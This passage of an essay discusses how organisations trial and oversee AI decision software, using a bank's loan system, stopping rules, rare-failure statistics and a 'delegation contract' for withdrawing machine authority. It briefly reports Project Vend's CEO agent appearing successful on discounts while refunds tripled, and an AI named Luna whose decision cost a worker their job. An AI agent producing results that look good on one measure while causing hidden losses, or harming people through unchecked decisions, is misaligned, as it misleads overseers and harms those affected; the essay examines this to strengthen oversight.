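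Supporters of trials can reply that the present arrangement also produces mistakes. If nobody knows which arrangement is better, a trial exposes only some applicants to the new one, rather than all of them. This is a strong argument for running a trial before a launch, but the bank must still tell applicants about the trial and give them a quick way to have a person reconsider a refusal. Andon Labs offers its shop workers some protection of this kind by employing them itself with guaranteed pay, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. How much this promise protected the worker who lost their job depends on how carefully a person examined Luna's decision.

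A stopping rule can limit the harm. Before the trial starts, the bank sets a result that will end it early, and gives the decision to somebody who does not gain from the software's success. Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm, to about 14 per cent with five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5 per cent significance level. To bring the chance back to 5 per cent, the bank would have to use a level of about 1.6 per cent at each check. For signs of harm, it might reasonably accept more false alarms, because stopping a good arrangement for a month usually does less harm than continuing a bad one.

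Stopping rules work poorly when harm appears late. At 500 loans a month under the new arrangement, the bank would have made about 6,000 of its 6,700 loans before the first month's borrowers had held their loans for a year. It would need earlier signs, such as a missed first payment, and these may not predict defaults well.

Rare disasters are harder to learn about through trials. If a trial of 6,700 cases produces no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,200 (the upper end of a 95 per cent range). At that rate, a bank making 100,000 decisions a year would have about 45 disasters. A larger trial is rarely a good solution, because it would expose more people to the danger. People can instead try to provoke the failure, as the journalists did, or search for its causes in advance. Von Hippel and Tyre expect designers to spend more on anticipating problems when failure has worse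 consequences, as in nuclear power plants. A bank can also cap the size of any loan that software may approve. None of these methods would find every rare failure, so learning by doing is the wrong way to start where one mistake could kill many people.

Firms may also learn only what they measure. A manager who counted only discounts would have called Project Vend's CEO agent a great success, although refunds had tripled. The managers of the conventional longwall considered it "very normal and well established", and had come to accept the lost time as natural because the mine had run that way for years. When Trist and colleagues presented their results, the managers first tried to explain the results away as a special case. Outsiders and the people affected by errors can help by choosing some of the measures. A refused applicant would probably want the bank to count how many refusals it reversed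 on appeal and how long that took.

The last objection is that people may lose skills they can't easily recover. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed, and the drop in detection at the Polish centres may have been temporary. There is some hope in the mining case too, since the miners rediscovered a form of group working under new technology. But the men had long experience of the work, and negotiations over the composite agreement still took a year and nearly broke down.

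Holmström's answer is to let the organisation withdraw the machine's authority at any time. His "delegation contract" is an internal record of what the software may do, what evidence it needs, when it must pass a case to a person, and who stays accountable. Someone must reapprove it after a model update, an incident or a change in how often people override the software. This is only a proposal, but it would at least have required someone to review the arrangement when the discounts returned.

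Holmström also warns that people's expertise can fade while they remain formally accountable. If that happened, the bank could not use its right to withdraw the software's authority. Before giving the software more powers, the bank could switch it off for a day in a few branches and see how many loans the officers can still decide, and how well.
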